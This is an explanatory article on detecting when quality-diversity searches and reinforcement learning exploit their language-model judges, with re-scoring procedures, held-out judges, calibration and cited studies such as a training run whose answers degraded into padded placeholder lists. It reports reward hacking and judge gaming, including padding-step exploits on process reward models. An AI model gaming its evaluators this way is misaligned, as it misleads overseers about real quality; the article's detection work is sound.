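# Detecting when an archive search exploits its judge: held-out judges and judge–human agreement over generations

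## How an archive can come to optimise its judge

An archive search is an optimisation method that returns many good solutions of different types, where an ordinary optimiser returns one. It stores these solutions in an archive, which has one cell for each type. Each cell holds at most one solution, called its elite, which is the highest-scoring solution of that type found so far. Computer scientists call these methods quality-diversity algorithms and have used them on robots, molecules and, more recently, writing.

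A search over robots can take its scores from a simulator, but short stories have no simulator, so developers often use a language model to score them. The search judge is the model whose scores decide what enters the archive. The intended quality is what the designers want those scores to measure. The scores can differ from the intended quality because a story may have a property, called a judge exploit, that raises its score without making it better. Over thousands of rounds, an archive can fill with exploits while every number the search records goes up.

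### The MAP-Elites loop

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced the most widely used algorithm of this kind, MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites). The user supplies two functions. One returns a solution's performance, such as a robot's speed, and the other returns its features, such as height, weight and energy use per metre. Dividing each feature into intervals gives a grid, and the algorithm looks for the fastest robot in each cell, for example the fastest tall, heavy, efficient robot and the fastest tall, heavy, inefficient one.

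The algorithm begins with random solutions and puts each into its cell. Then it repeats four steps:

1. Pick an elite at random from the archive.
2. Vary it, by mutating it or combining it with another elite.
3. Score the new candidate and compute its features, which determine its cell.
4. If that cell is empty, or if the candidate scores higher than the current elite, put the candidate there and discard the old occupant.

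One round of producing, scoring and inserting candidates is a generation.

Solutions compete only within their own cell, so a heavy robot never has to beat a light one, and the archive keeps improvements in mediocre regions that a single global contest would discard. Over many generations, though, a lineage can move between regions. In an experiment with small neural networks, Mouret and Clune found that most elites had parents from nearby in the grid, and no sampled elite had a parent more than halfway across it. But when they traced the full lineages of four randomly chosen elites, the lineages ran through many different regions. They count this as a strength, since a solution from one region can be a stepping stone to a better one elsewhere. It also means that a trick that raises the score in one cell can spread to others.

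*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) states the replacement rule in its current form: a candidate replaces a cell's elite only if its score is strictly higher. The basic algorithm scores each solution once, on arrival, and keeps that score until the solution is replaced, so a cell's score can only rise.

Researchers usually track two summary figures. Coverage is the fraction of cells with an elite in them. The QD-score is the sum of the elites' scores over all filled cells,

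QD-score = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ,

where sᵢ is the recorded score of the elite in the i-th filled cell. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) describes the aim of MAP-Elites as maximising this sum. It goes up in two ways, as *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026) points out: more cells fill, or the scores in filled cells improve. With non-negative scores it can't go down, because cells never empty and recorded scores never fall. A rising QD-score curve is therefore partly a product of the bookkeeping, which is why work on noisy problems uses a corrected QD-score based on fresh evaluations.

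### Handing the loop to language models

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), or QDAIF, keeps this loop but uses language models to generate variations, score their quality and assign them to cells. In its short-story experiments, the task is to write a story about a suspicious spy and a rich politician.

To produce a variation, the search prompts a 13-billion-parameter model with three existing texts as samples of the genre, and the model continues the pattern with a new one.

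For quality, a second model, with 70 billion parameters, reads the new text together with a question: does it contain a high-quality short story about a suspicious spy and a rich politician? The prompt spells out what that means, including good flow, an interesting plot and no repeated sentences or stray titles and URLs. The model has to answer "yes" or "no", and the score comes from the log-probability that it assigns to one answer against the other. Normalised over the two answers, that is

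score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

a number between 0 and 1. What this measures is how much probability the model puts on "yes". A decent story and a brilliant one can both sit at 0.99, and near the top of the range a small difference in score may have little to do with how good the stories are. The replacement rule acts on it all the same.

Cell assignment uses the same device. The judge has to choose between "horror" and "romance", and the probabilities place the story on an axis of 20 cells. The cells are narrower towards the ends of the axis, because equal steps in the model's probability don't correspond to equal changes in the text. A standard run lasts 2,000 iterations. (The settings also allow each cell to store up to 100 texts. The QD-score counts only the best of them, and the stricter one-elite rule is the simpler case to reason about.)

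QDAIF reached higher QD-scores than all the baselines in these experiments, but the search judge produced the scores for both QDAIF and the baselines. A method that was merely better at finding the judge's weak points would also have scored higher.

In a separate poetry experiment, GPT-4 rated each poem from 1 to 10 and assigned it one of five genres and one of five tones, which gives 25 cells. Repeated ratings of the same poem differed by at most one point. That is fairly steady, but one point is also the smallest gap between two whole-number ratings, so it is enough to decide whether one poem replaces another.

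Some newer systems decide which entries to keep without using a numerical score. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, a language-model judge first decides whether an entry is novel compared with its nearest neighbours in the archive. If it is, the entry joins the archive. If not, the judge compares it with the single nearest neighbour, in shuffled order and without being told which is new, and the stronger one stays. This removes any bias for or against new entries, but an entry that the judge prefers for the wrong reasons still wins the comparison.

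### Exploits in real searches

The clearest case comes from an early version of QDAIF. Aleph Alpha's *Quality Diversity through AI Feedback*, a blog post of May 2023, describes a search for reviews of the film *Die Hard*. The quality score was each review's similarity to the reference string "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'", measured with an embedding model, which turns similar texts into nearby vectors. By iteration 500, the search had produced "This is review for the movie Die Hard." for a cell at the positive end of the sentiment axis. This text is very close to the reference string but says nothing about the film.

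An embedding model is a crude judge. A prompted language model is better at marking such texts down, but the sample outputs in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* still include some odd ones. In a run that began without hand-written examples, a candidate from iteration 503 scored 0.996. It opens with the title and author of a John le Carré novel, although the judge's prompt lists titles as a fault. It then announces a short story about a suspicious spy and a rich politician, and gives two sentences of muddled plot. The announcement repeats wording from the judge's prompt, but this may have come by accident from the generating model's prompt, which contains similar wording. Either way, a high score would keep the wording in circulation. In the paper's human study, scores between 0.995 and 1 no longer tracked people's ratings, which led the researchers to suspect reward hacking, the usual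 name in machine learning for this kind of exploitation.

### Four things inside one score

To talk about this precisely it helps to take a score apart. Write the search judge's score for one story as

s = q + c + u + e.

Here q is the intended quality. The shared error c is a repeatable mistake that the search judge and some other judge both make, such as overrating long and polished sentences. The judge-specific error u is a repeatable mistake that only the search judge makes, such as overrating stories that echo its own prompt. The scoring noise e is the part of the score that changes when the same judge scores the same story again.

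The formula adapts one from Afrin and Shihab (2026). Their paper, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, studies panels of judges and models each judge's calibrated score as target quality plus an offset for the prompt plus an error that depends on the response. One version of the model divides that error into a shared part and a judge-specific part. Here, scoring noise has its own term, e, because an archive stores single scores, including lucky ones. The size of e depends on how the judge scores. A judge that samples a rating from 1 to 10 will vary between calls, but one that reads off the probability of "yes" for a fixed prompt should return almost the same number each time, making e close to zero.

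The prompt offset doesn't affect which candidate wins a cell, because it is the same for every candidate competing for that cell. If the judge marks every horror story half a point too low, the same story still wins each horror cell. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the general point that a judge whose score is the true reward plus a constant is miscalibrated but still ranks outputs perfectly. Only errors that differ between candidates for the same cell can change which one wins.

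### Why the highest score selects for all four

A newcomer with score s′ replaces an elite with score s when s′ > s. In terms of the four parts, that condition is

(q′ − q) + (c′ − c) + (u′ − u) + (e′ − e) > 0.

The archive selects stories only by their total score, so a story that is 0.4 points worse than the elite but contains a phrase that raises the search judge's score by 0.7 will score 0.3 points higher and replace the elite in its cell.

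A simple model shows roughly how large this effect can be. Suppose 100 candidates compete for one cell, and the four terms are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point for quality and 0.5 for each of the three errors. The total score then has a standard deviation of about 1.32, and the best of the 100 scores is on average about 3.3 points above the mean. Each term contributes in proportion to its variance, so roughly 1.9 of those points are quality and 1.4 are error, even though the errors average zero across all candidates.

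More searching increases the overstatement, but slowly. For a search that draws K candidates and keeps the top scorer, Afrin and Shihab prove that the expected excess of score over quality is at most the prompt offset plus √(2v log K), where v measures the spread of the errors. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 multiplies the second term by about 1.4. The bound also holds for searches that react to earlier scores, provided the errors of new candidates stay centred on zero given everything that has happened so far.

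An archive probably violates that condition, because offspring resemble their parents. If an elite owes its place to an echo of the judge's prompt, a language model's imitation of it will often contain the echo too, and so start out with a positive error. Offspring can inherit quality, shared error and judge-specific error, which are all properties of the text, but not scoring noise, which stays in the recorded score of one elite. Quality may also stop rising before error does, because there is a limit to how good a story a given model can write. Once the easy improvements are in the archive, most of the remaining difference between two candidates' scores for a cell may be error.

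An archive can come to exploit its judge even if the generator isn't trying to cheat. Wahi argues that preferentially keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a system on its evaluator's mistakes. His example is a production system that optimised prompts without an archive but followed the same steps as the archive loop: it made a variant, scored it, and kept it if the score was higher. One change to a prompt raised the judge's pass rate for the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the vocabulary the judge favoured, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

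There is also direct evidence that MAP-Elites is good at collecting exploits. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) used it to attack models that score a mathematical solution step by step. They edited correct solutions so that the final answer became wrong, and kept the edit that raised the score most for each of 25 combinations of edit type and edit size. On one model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, padding the solution with plausible-looking verification steps produced 44 exploits, the largest of which raised the score by 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1.

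The overall score was the average of the step scores, so adding m steps with mean score ū to k steps with mean r̄ changes it by (ū − r̄) × m/(k + m). For example, if a wrong answer has five steps averaging 0.6, adding five padding steps that score 0.95 raises its overall score by 0.175. When Shihab and Afrin used the lowest step score instead of the average, only one exploit remained. Their search rewarded only exploits, so the number it found is little evidence of how often exploits would end up in an ordinary archive, where real improvements compete for the same cells. Their results do show that simple edits can produce exploits.

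### An invented story archive

The following example and its numbers are invented. An archive has 20 cells, one for each kind of short story, and all are full from the start. The search judge scores stories from 0 to 10. A second language model, the held-out judge, and a group of human raters also score the stories, but their scores never influence the search. Calibration at the start gives all three a mean score of 5.0 on the initial archive.

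After 100 generations the designers save a copy of the archive (a checkpoint) and collect four means from it.

| Source of the scores | Mean at the start | Mean after 100 generations | Terms still inflated by the search | QD-score after 100 generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search judge, recorded during the search | 5.0 | 9.0 | q, c, u, e | 180 |
| Search judge, scoring the same stories again | 5.0 | 8.4 | q, c, u | 168 |
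| Held-out judge | 5.0 | 6.9 | q, c | 138 |
| Human raters | 5.0 | 6.1 | q | 122 |

Each step down the table removes one term. Scoring the stories again replaces lucky noise with fresh noise, which averages out, and the mean falls by 0.6. The held-out judge lacks the search judge's own repeatable errors, which accounts for another 1.5. It has errors of its own, but nothing in the search selected for those, so in this example they average zero. The remaining 0.8 between the held-out judge and the humans is error that both judges share. What is left is the rise in the human ratings from 5.0 to 6.1. So

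4.0 = 0.6 (noise) + 1.5 (judge-specific error) + 0.8 (shared error) + 1.1 (real improvement).

The stories did get better, by a little over a quarter of what the search recorded.

The split depends on assumptions that a real archive may not meet. One is that the errors simply add up. Scores are capped at 10, so a story worth 9 that also contains an exploit worth 2 still gets at most 10. A judge might also reward a phrase only in stories that are otherwise competent, and then quality and error don't separate cleanly.

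Another is the common scale. Matching the means at 5.0 aligns the evaluators' scores at one point, but doesn't ensure that they move by the same amount when quality changes. Suppose the held-out judge's scores move by only 0.7 points whenever the search judge's move by 1. A real improvement of 3.4 points on the search judge's scale would then show up as about 2.4 on the held-out judge's, and the 1-point difference would look like judge-specific error. Wahi warns that a gap between two rewards changes with their units and offsets. Afrin and Shihab rescale every judge on a calibration set separate from the search, and note that converting scores to ranks does not by itself make them comparable in this way.

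The split between c and u also depends on the choice of held-out judge. A judge more similar to the search judge would give a mean above 6.9, and some of the 1.5 would then count as shared error.

The example treats human ratings as the intended quality. Wahi calls true reward an idealisation that any real study must approximate with tests, expert review or another imperfect measure. If the human raters also overrate long and polished sentences, the 1.1 includes their error and the real improvement is smaller.

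## Re-scoring with the same judge to separate luck from exploitation

In the invented story archive, the mean score fell from 9.0 to 8.4 when the search judge scored the same stories again. This can happen even if the judge has no exploitable flaw. If its scores vary from one call to the next, the search keeps the highest of many noisy scores, which is usually high partly by luck.

### A cell keeps its luckiest score

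Suppose that 20 equally good stories reach one cell in turn, and that the judge's scores are noisy but right on average. The cell ends up with the story that got the highest of the 20 scores, and that score tends to be too high because of luck. The basic algorithm never scores an elite again, so the error stays in the archive.

*Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes how a lucky elite can be displaced only by an even luckier solution, so the recorded scores rise until they become unrealistic. The rise slows over time because, among equally good candidates, the 21st has a 1 in 21 chance of setting a new record and the 100th has a 1 in 100 chance.

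To work out the size of the effect, let n candidates for a cell have the same quality q and scores q + e₁, …, q + eₙ. The noise terms are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The cell records q + M, where M is the largest noise term, so the expected excess of the record over the quality is E[M]. An upper limit for it takes four steps:

1. For any t > 0, exp(t·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)]. This is Jensen's inequality, which holds because the exponential function is convex.
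2. exp(tM) is one of the n terms exp(teᵢ), so it can't exceed their sum. Each term has mean exp(t²σ²/2), and therefore E[exp(tM)] ≤ n·exp(t²σ²/2).
3. Combining the two and taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n)/σ, which gives E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln n).

This has the same form as Afrin and Shihab's bound on the total error, applied here to noise alone. For very large n the limit is also a good approximation, but at realistic sizes it is too high. The exact value is σ·mₙ, where

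mₙ = ∫ x · n·φ(x)·Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

with φ the standard normal density and Φ the probability of a draw below x. The integrand weights x by the density of the maximum at x: one of the n draws lands there and the other n − 1 fall below it.

| Candidates for the cell (n) | Exact mₙ | √(2 ln n) | Expected excess when σ = 0.32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 0.60 |
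| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 1.04 |

With 20 candidates and σ = 0.32, the expected excess is 0.32 × 1.87, or about 0.60, which would account for the whole drop from 9.0 to 8.4. The square-root formula would give 0.78.

The excess is largest when the candidates are equal in quality. If the quality of the 20 candidates varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner depends mostly on quality, and the noise in the winning score averages about 0.18. But candidates tend to become more alike as a search runs out of improvements, so the excess probably rises towards its maximum late in a run.

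Lucky scores also keep better solutions out of the archive. Suppose an elite's recorded score is 0.60 too high and a newcomer is really 0.3 points better. The newcomer needs a lucky draw of more than 0.3 to replace the elite, which happens about one time in six when σ = 0.32. Re-scoring the archive afterwards corrects the recorded scores but doesn't recover the better stories that the search discarded.

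### The corrected archive

Noise can affect a solution's type as well as its score. A judge may label the same borderline story horror on one call and romance on the next, so the story could land in either an empty cell or a crowded one. In *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms*, Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues (2020) ran a search in which only the behaviour features were noisy. The search collected 2,937 solutions with one evaluation per candidate and 1,957 with five. The researchers think the smaller collection is closer to the range of behaviours the swarms can really produce.

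Quality-diversity researchers therefore correct the scores and the types together. Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022), in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, set out the usual procedure:

1. Take the archive as it stands and keep the measurements that follow away from the search.
2. Evaluate every elite N more times, recording its quality and its features each time.
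3. Average the N new values. The original score stays out of the average, since the search selected the elite for having a high one.
4. Insert all the elites into an empty archive under the usual rules, using the averages. If two of them land in the same cell, the better one stays.

The result is the corrected archive, and the sum of its scores is the corrected QD-score. The QD-score loss is the fraction of the recorded value that disappears:

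loss = (recorded QD-score − corrected QD-score) / recorded QD-score.

In the story archive, where every story stays in its cell, the QD-score falls from 180 to 168, a loss of 6.7%. Suppose instead that three of the 20 stories belong in cells that better stories already occupy. The corrected archive then has 17 stories and a QD-score of about 143, a loss of 21%, although the judge's scores are no more inflated than in the first case. Also comparing the mean score of the same elites before and after re-scoring, without moving them, isolates the change in scores.

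The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Flageat and colleagues subtract the lowest score before adding up the archive. If the designers of the story archive counted only points above 5, the same fall of 12 points would take the QD-score from 80 to 68, a loss of 15%. Percentage losses from experiments with different scales aren't directly comparable.

The number of re-evaluations depends on what the designers want to know. Averaging N scores divides the noise by √N, as Flageat and Cully (2020) note in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*. Early work used N = 50. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* tested this choice against 16,384 re-evaluations, which it treated as the truth. The error did not fall noticeably beyond 512 re-evaluations, and using means or medians made little difference. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues, 2023) used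 1,024.

That many repeat scores are practical in a fast simulator but expensive with a language model. Estimating only how far the archive's mean is inflated takes fewer, because noise also averages out across elites. With σ = 0.32, re-scoring 20 stories once each gives a mean with a standard error of 0.32/√20, or about 0.07, which is precise enough to detect an excess of 0.60. Identifying which individual stories were lucky takes far more calls.

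### How much robot archives lose

| Work | Tasks | Noise | Re-evaluations per elite | Result for MAP-Elites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flageat and Cully | Mathematical test function, robot arm, six-legged robot | Gaussian, 0.05 on quality and 0.01 on features | 50 | Fewer than 20% of elites were in the right cell |
| Flageat and colleagues (2022) | Four simulated walking robots | Random starting joint positions | 50 | Higher QD-score loss than all but one other method on three of the four tasks |
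| *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* | Robot arm, six-legged robot, two walking robots | Gaussian on quality and features, or random starting positions and speeds | 512 | Consistently the worst QD-score loss |
| Grillotti and colleagues | Robot arm, two walking robots | Gaussian with standard deviation 0.01, or random starting positions and speeds | 1,024 | Corrected QD-scores of 506, 118 and 67 |

Grillotti and colleagues also tested a method on the same tasks that evaluated every candidate 32 times before insertion, within the same total budget. It reached corrected QD-scores of 534, 307 and 169. The single-evaluation scores in the last row are about 5% lower on the arm and less than half as high on both walking robots. Because both archives' scores are corrected, these differences measure the good solutions lost to luck, not how far either archive's recorded scores were inflated.

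Flageat and colleagues also ran PGA-MAP-Elites, a variant that improves half of its candidates with gradients, on the four walking tasks. After re-evaluation, the highest score in its archive fell by less than 20% on every task and by less than 5% on two. Ordinary MAP-Elites lost significantly more on all four. Both methods evaluate each candidate once and follow the same replacement rule, so the difference in inflation must come from the candidates. The gradient steps seem to lead to robots that walk in much the same way from any starting position.

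A comparison with random search supports the repeated-draws explanation. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, an archive filled with random solutions had a smaller loss than MAP-Elites on three of four tasks. MAP-Elites keeps producing near-copies of its elites, and each near-copy is another chance at a lucky score. On one walking task, the random archive also had the higher corrected QD-score.

Apart from the test function, all of these experiments are about robots. The formula for the expected maximum also applies to stories, since it requires only noisy scores and a rule that keeps the highest. The losses may be larger or smaller for stories, because they depend on how noisy the evaluator is and how many candidates compete for each cell.

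### When the judge is a language model

Designers can measure σ before the search begins. They score a set of texts twice with the search judge, take the standard deviation of the differences, and divide it by √2, because each difference contains two noise terms.

For a judge that gives whole-number ratings, the formula that assumes normally distributed noise can be inaccurate. Take a poem that gets a 7 on half of all calls and an 8 on the other half, which fits the one-point variation that the QDAIF paper reports for GPT-4. Its average is 7.5 and σ is 0.5. Among five such poems, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets an 8. Once one does, the excess stays at 0.5 however many more such poems arrive. The first poem to get an 8 also keeps its cell against equally good poems, because a tie doesn't replace an elite.

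Some judges have hardly any noise, as should be true of the yes-or-no story judge in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*. Re-scoring then returns the recorded score, so the loss is zero. This rules out luck between calls but doesn't show whether the search exploited the judge. The formula for the expected maximum works for any error that varies independently between candidates, including the fixed errors of a deterministic judge. If such a judge misjudges stories by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.32, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good stories still gets a score about 0.60 too high on average. Re-scoring that story repeats the error exactly.

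A measured loss of zero can also be misleading if the software caches the judge's answers, because re-scoring then returns the old score even when the judge is noisy. Conversely, scores may fall because the provider updated the model between the search and the re-scoring. To help catch this, the designers can set aside a random control sample of candidates when they are first scored, whether or not they enter the archive, and later re-score them along with the elites. Nobody selected these candidates for high scores, so their mean should stay the same. If it falls too, the judge has probably changed.

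Changing the judge's prompt, unlike re-scoring with the same one, tests how much of the score depends on the prompt's wording. Suppose the designers write five paraphrases of the question that the search judge answers, and calibrate each to a mean of 5.0 on the initial stories. The original prompt gives the final archive a fresh mean of 8.4, and the paraphrases give 7.9. The difference of 0.5 is the part of the judge-specific error that depends on wording. It isn't luck, because the original prompt would give 8.4 again. Stories that echo the prompt, as one of the QDAIF outputs may have done, would lose points in this test. Stories that exploit a bias in the model itself, such as a bias toward long sentences, would lose none if the bias is the same under any wording.

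A judge choosing between "horror" and "romance" may also favour whichever comes first. If the prompt always lists them in the same order, this bias is a repeatable error that shows up only when the judge is asked in both orders. *QD-Rec* shuffles the two entries it compares, which turns a position bias into noise, so a weak entry can still win because it was in the favoured position. *QD-Rec* has no recorded scores to correct, so designers of such a system would have to save the losing entries and run the comparisons again. If two entries are equally good, the earlier winner should win only about half of the repeats.

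### Why this step comes before any other judge

Designers often look for exploitation by computing a score gap, the search judge's mean score minus another evaluator's mean on the same outputs and a common scale. In the story archive, the gap to the held-out judge is 2.1 with the recorded scores and 1.5 with fresh ones, so using the recorded scores would overstate the judge-specific error by 40%.

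The mistake gets worse over a long run. Suppose a judge has no repeatable errors and σ = 0.32, and the search has stopped improving its stories. After 20 candidates per cell, the recorded scores are about 0.60 above what any fair evaluator would give, and after 200 they are about 0.88 above. On a chart, this increase of almost half would look like growing exploitation, even though neither the stories nor the judge changed. Fresh scores from the same judge remove this effect, as long as the designers don't select on those scores too, for instance by reporting only the best of several runs.

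If the scores hold up on re-scoring, the noise is small, but that is no evidence that the stories are good. The mean would stay close to 8.4 after a hundred readings, although the human raters gave the same stories 6.1.

Removing noise during the search can leave slightly more exploitation in the archive. *Extract-QD Framework* proposes a method that uses a quarter of each generation's evaluations to re-evaluate elites, and it matched or beat the other methods on the robot tasks used to compare them. With a flawed judge, though, reducing noise makes selection more sensitive to every repeatable part of the score, including the judge's consistent errors. In the earlier model with 100 candidates for one cell, removing the scoring noise raises the winner's average quality from 1.90 to 2.05 points above the mean, and its judge-specific error from 0.47 to 0.51.

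## Scoring the archive with a judge the search never saw

Re-scoring a story with the search judge can't reveal a mistake that judge makes every time, but a held-out judge may not make the same mistake. If the held-out judge's scores rise much less than the search judge's, the search has probably been selecting for the search judge's errors.

### The two-judge procedure

1. Before the search, choose the held-out judge and record its exact model version, prompt, rubric (the list of criteria it applies, if it has one) and settings. Someone who chooses the judge afterwards may, without meaning to, choose the one that flatters the result.
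2. Also before the search, score a calibration set with both judges. The texts should come from outside the search and range from poor to excellent.
3. Save the archive at regular checkpoints, starting with generation 0.
4. Have both judges score the same texts from each checkpoint. Use fresh scores from the search judge, and keep both sets of scores away from the search.
5. Convert the held-out scores to the search judge's scale. Plot the two means, S and H, the score gap G = S − H, and the change in the gap since generation 0.

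To keep a provider's model updates from creating a false trend, designers can store the texts and score all checkpoints in one shuffled batch after the run. If they want results during the run, they can re-score the calibration set each time and check that its mean hasn't changed.

Testing the search judge once before the run doesn't replace the checkpoints. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic graders and describes one that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once the model writing the answers got stronger. The texts in an archive also change during a search, so a judge that does well on the first generation may do badly on the hundredth.

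The result can also depend on which held-out judge the designers choose. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) tested language models on marketing ideas and found that changing the judge often changed the models' ranking. It recommends using judges from several vendors. Designers who use several held-out judges can check whether a gap appears with all of them or only reflects one judge's preferences.

### Putting both judges on one scale

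In the invented story archive, let the calibration set be 200 stories. The search judge gives them a mean of 5.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the held-out judge gives them a mean of 6.0 with a standard deviation of 1.05. The held-out judge is more generous but spreads its scores less. Matching the means and the spreads converts a held-out score h to

h′ = 5.5 + (1.5 / 1.05) × (h − 6.0).

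Conversion to the common scale changes the initial archive's held-out mean from 5.65 to 5.0 and the final archive's from 6.98 to 6.9. On that scale, the gap increases by 1.5. With raw scores, it would go from −0.65 to 1.42, a change of 2.07, overstating the increase by 38%.

Matching the judges' spreads works better than using a regression that predicts the search judge's scores from the held-out judge's. The slope of that regression is the ratio of the spreads multiplied by the correlation between the judges. With a correlation of 0.7, the slope is 1.43 × 0.7 = 1.0, which leaves the held-out scores as narrow as before and brings back the change of 2.07. Scoring noise can still distort the ratio by widening one judge's spread, but averaging several scores per calibration story reduces that problem.

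Calibration is also reliable only within the range of scores it covers. If the search judge gives no calibration story more than a 7, the designers don't know how the two judges' scores compare when the search judge gives an 8.4.

With invented values for the checkpoints in between, the converted results look like this:

| Generation | Search judge, fresh scores | Held-out judge, converted | Score gap |
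| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 25 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| 75 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 1.5 |

The search judge's final mean score is 8.4 and the held-out judge's is 6.9. This 1.5-point gap arose entirely during the search, as the search judge's mean rose by 3.4 points and the held-out judge's by 1.9. The held-out judge's scores therefore reflect about 56% of the improvement measured by the search judge.

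Most of the early improvement appears in both judges' scores, but after generation 50 the search judge's mean rises by another 0.9 while the held-out judge's mean ends at its generation-50 level. Gupta and Joshi call it a plateau when true quality stalls while the optimised score rises, and a divergence when true quality falls. The held-out mean's drop from 7.1 to 6.9 looks like a divergence, but with only 20 stories it could be noise.

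### Which texts to score

In an archive of 20 cells, both judges can score every elite. For an archive with thousands of cells, designers can draw a random sample of cells and score the elites in those same cells at every checkpoint.

Scoring a random sample of new offspring before the search decides which to keep shows whether exploits are spreading. If the elites have a gap of 1.5 and the offspring a gap of 1.1, the generator is copying most of the exploits from the parents, and deleting the worst elites won't remove them. If the offspring have a gap of only 0.1, the errors are mostly confined to particular elites.

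Even without selection, the stories may change in ways that affect the two judges' scores differently. For instance, each rewrite may make a story slightly longer, and length may raise the search judge's scores more than the held-out judge's. To measure this, designers can build a control archive with the same generator, cells and number of candidates, but use a coin toss to determine whether each new story replaces the one in its cell. If the gap in the control archive grows by 0.2 over 100 generations, selection accounts for about 1.3 of the 1.5 points of growth in the real archive. The control archive needs quality scores only at the checkpoints.

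Designers also need the results for each cell. An average gap of 1.5 could mean that every story is overrated by 1.5 points, or that 16 stories are overrated by 0.5 points and four by 5.5. In the second case, most of the archive is usable, but four cells are nearly worthless.

An average can also change because new cells fill. If a search fills ten difficult cells late in the run with mediocre stories, both curves may fall even though no existing story got worse. Comparing only the cells that were full at both checkpoints avoids this. But each cell's gap is based on a single story, so a large gap is stronger evidence if neighbouring cells share it or it persists over several checkpoints.

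If the search judge also assigns stories to cells, a story could take a horror cell even though no other judge would label it horror. The held-out judge should therefore assign the elites to cells too, so that the designers can report how often the two judges agree.

### A training run that its judge overrated

The most detailed two-judge measurements come from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

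In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions. The training judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a rubric written for that prompt, usually with almost 30 criteria. The reward was the weighted share of criteria the judge accepted. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to new prompts. The held-out judge cost 20 times as much, too expensive for training but affordable for periodic checks.

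The medical test used 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. For the largest model, scores from the held-out judge and the training judge both rose at first. The held-out score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. The held-out score fell much further on science questions, from 67.5% to about 46%. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found the same rise and fall when training against learned reward models.

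The late part of these runs shows how different the same model can look to different evaluators:

| Mean score over steps 400–600, largest model | Medical | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training judge, training prompts | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| Training judge, new prompts | 68.5% | 87.6% |
| Held-out judge, new prompts | 28.2% | 50.4% |

The new prompts have different rubrics and may be harder, so the drop from the first row to the second isn't by itself a sign of exploitation. The second and third rows use the same answers and rubrics, so only the judge differs.

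To see where the judges disagree, Yang and colleagues compute an overclaim fraction, the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and the held-out judge rejects. The underclaim fraction is the reverse. When every criterion counts equally, the two are related to the gap by

gap = overclaim − underclaim,

because criteria on which the judges agree cancel out. At step 600 of the medical run, the training judge accepted 87.7% of the criteria that describe something desirable, and the held-out judge accepted 48.7%. The overclaim fraction was 41.5% and the underclaim fraction 2.5%, which gives the same gap of 39.0 points. The training judge's errors were therefore almost all in the model's favour. With purely random errors, more of the disagreements would have gone the other way.

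A lenient judge would also make one-sided errors, even if the model hadn't learned to exploit it. Yang and colleagues therefore treat divergence between the two judges' scores as the sign of exploitation, and never interpret the size of the gap. If the training judge scores q + a and the held-out judge scores q + b, where q is true quality and a and b are constant biases, the gap is a − b at every checkpoint. Both curves then follow q, so constant biases can't make one fall while the other rises.

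A difference in scale between the judges can widen the gap between their scores, but it can't make the curves diverge, because real improvement still raises both scores. A divergence is therefore stronger evidence of exploitation than a growing gap.

The argument fails if the held-out judge's errors change during the run. For example, if it penalises bulleted lists too heavily and training fills the answers with lists, the scores it gives may fall even though the answers are no worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also examined the answers. Late in training, these were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and on science questions every answer reached the length limit. That makes a real decline in quality more likely than a change in the held-out judge's bias.

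As a remedy, rubric dropout removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't rely on any one criterion being rewarded. Dropping about half the criteria raised the largest model's late held-out score from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. On the medical training prompts, the training judge scored the better model slightly lower, at 97.6% compared with 98.0%, so choosing by training score would have picked the worse model. Nearly all of these results come from a single run per setting, which makes the small medical difference less certain than the science one.

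### Holding out the model, the rubric or both

A held-out judge can differ from the search judge in its model, its prompt and rubric, or both. Scoring the story archive with all four combinations shows how much each difference matters. The 7.9 below comes from the earlier test with reworded prompts, and the 7.2 is a new invented figure.

| | Search judge's prompt | New prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
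| Search judge's model | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Held-out judge's model | 7.2 | 6.9 |

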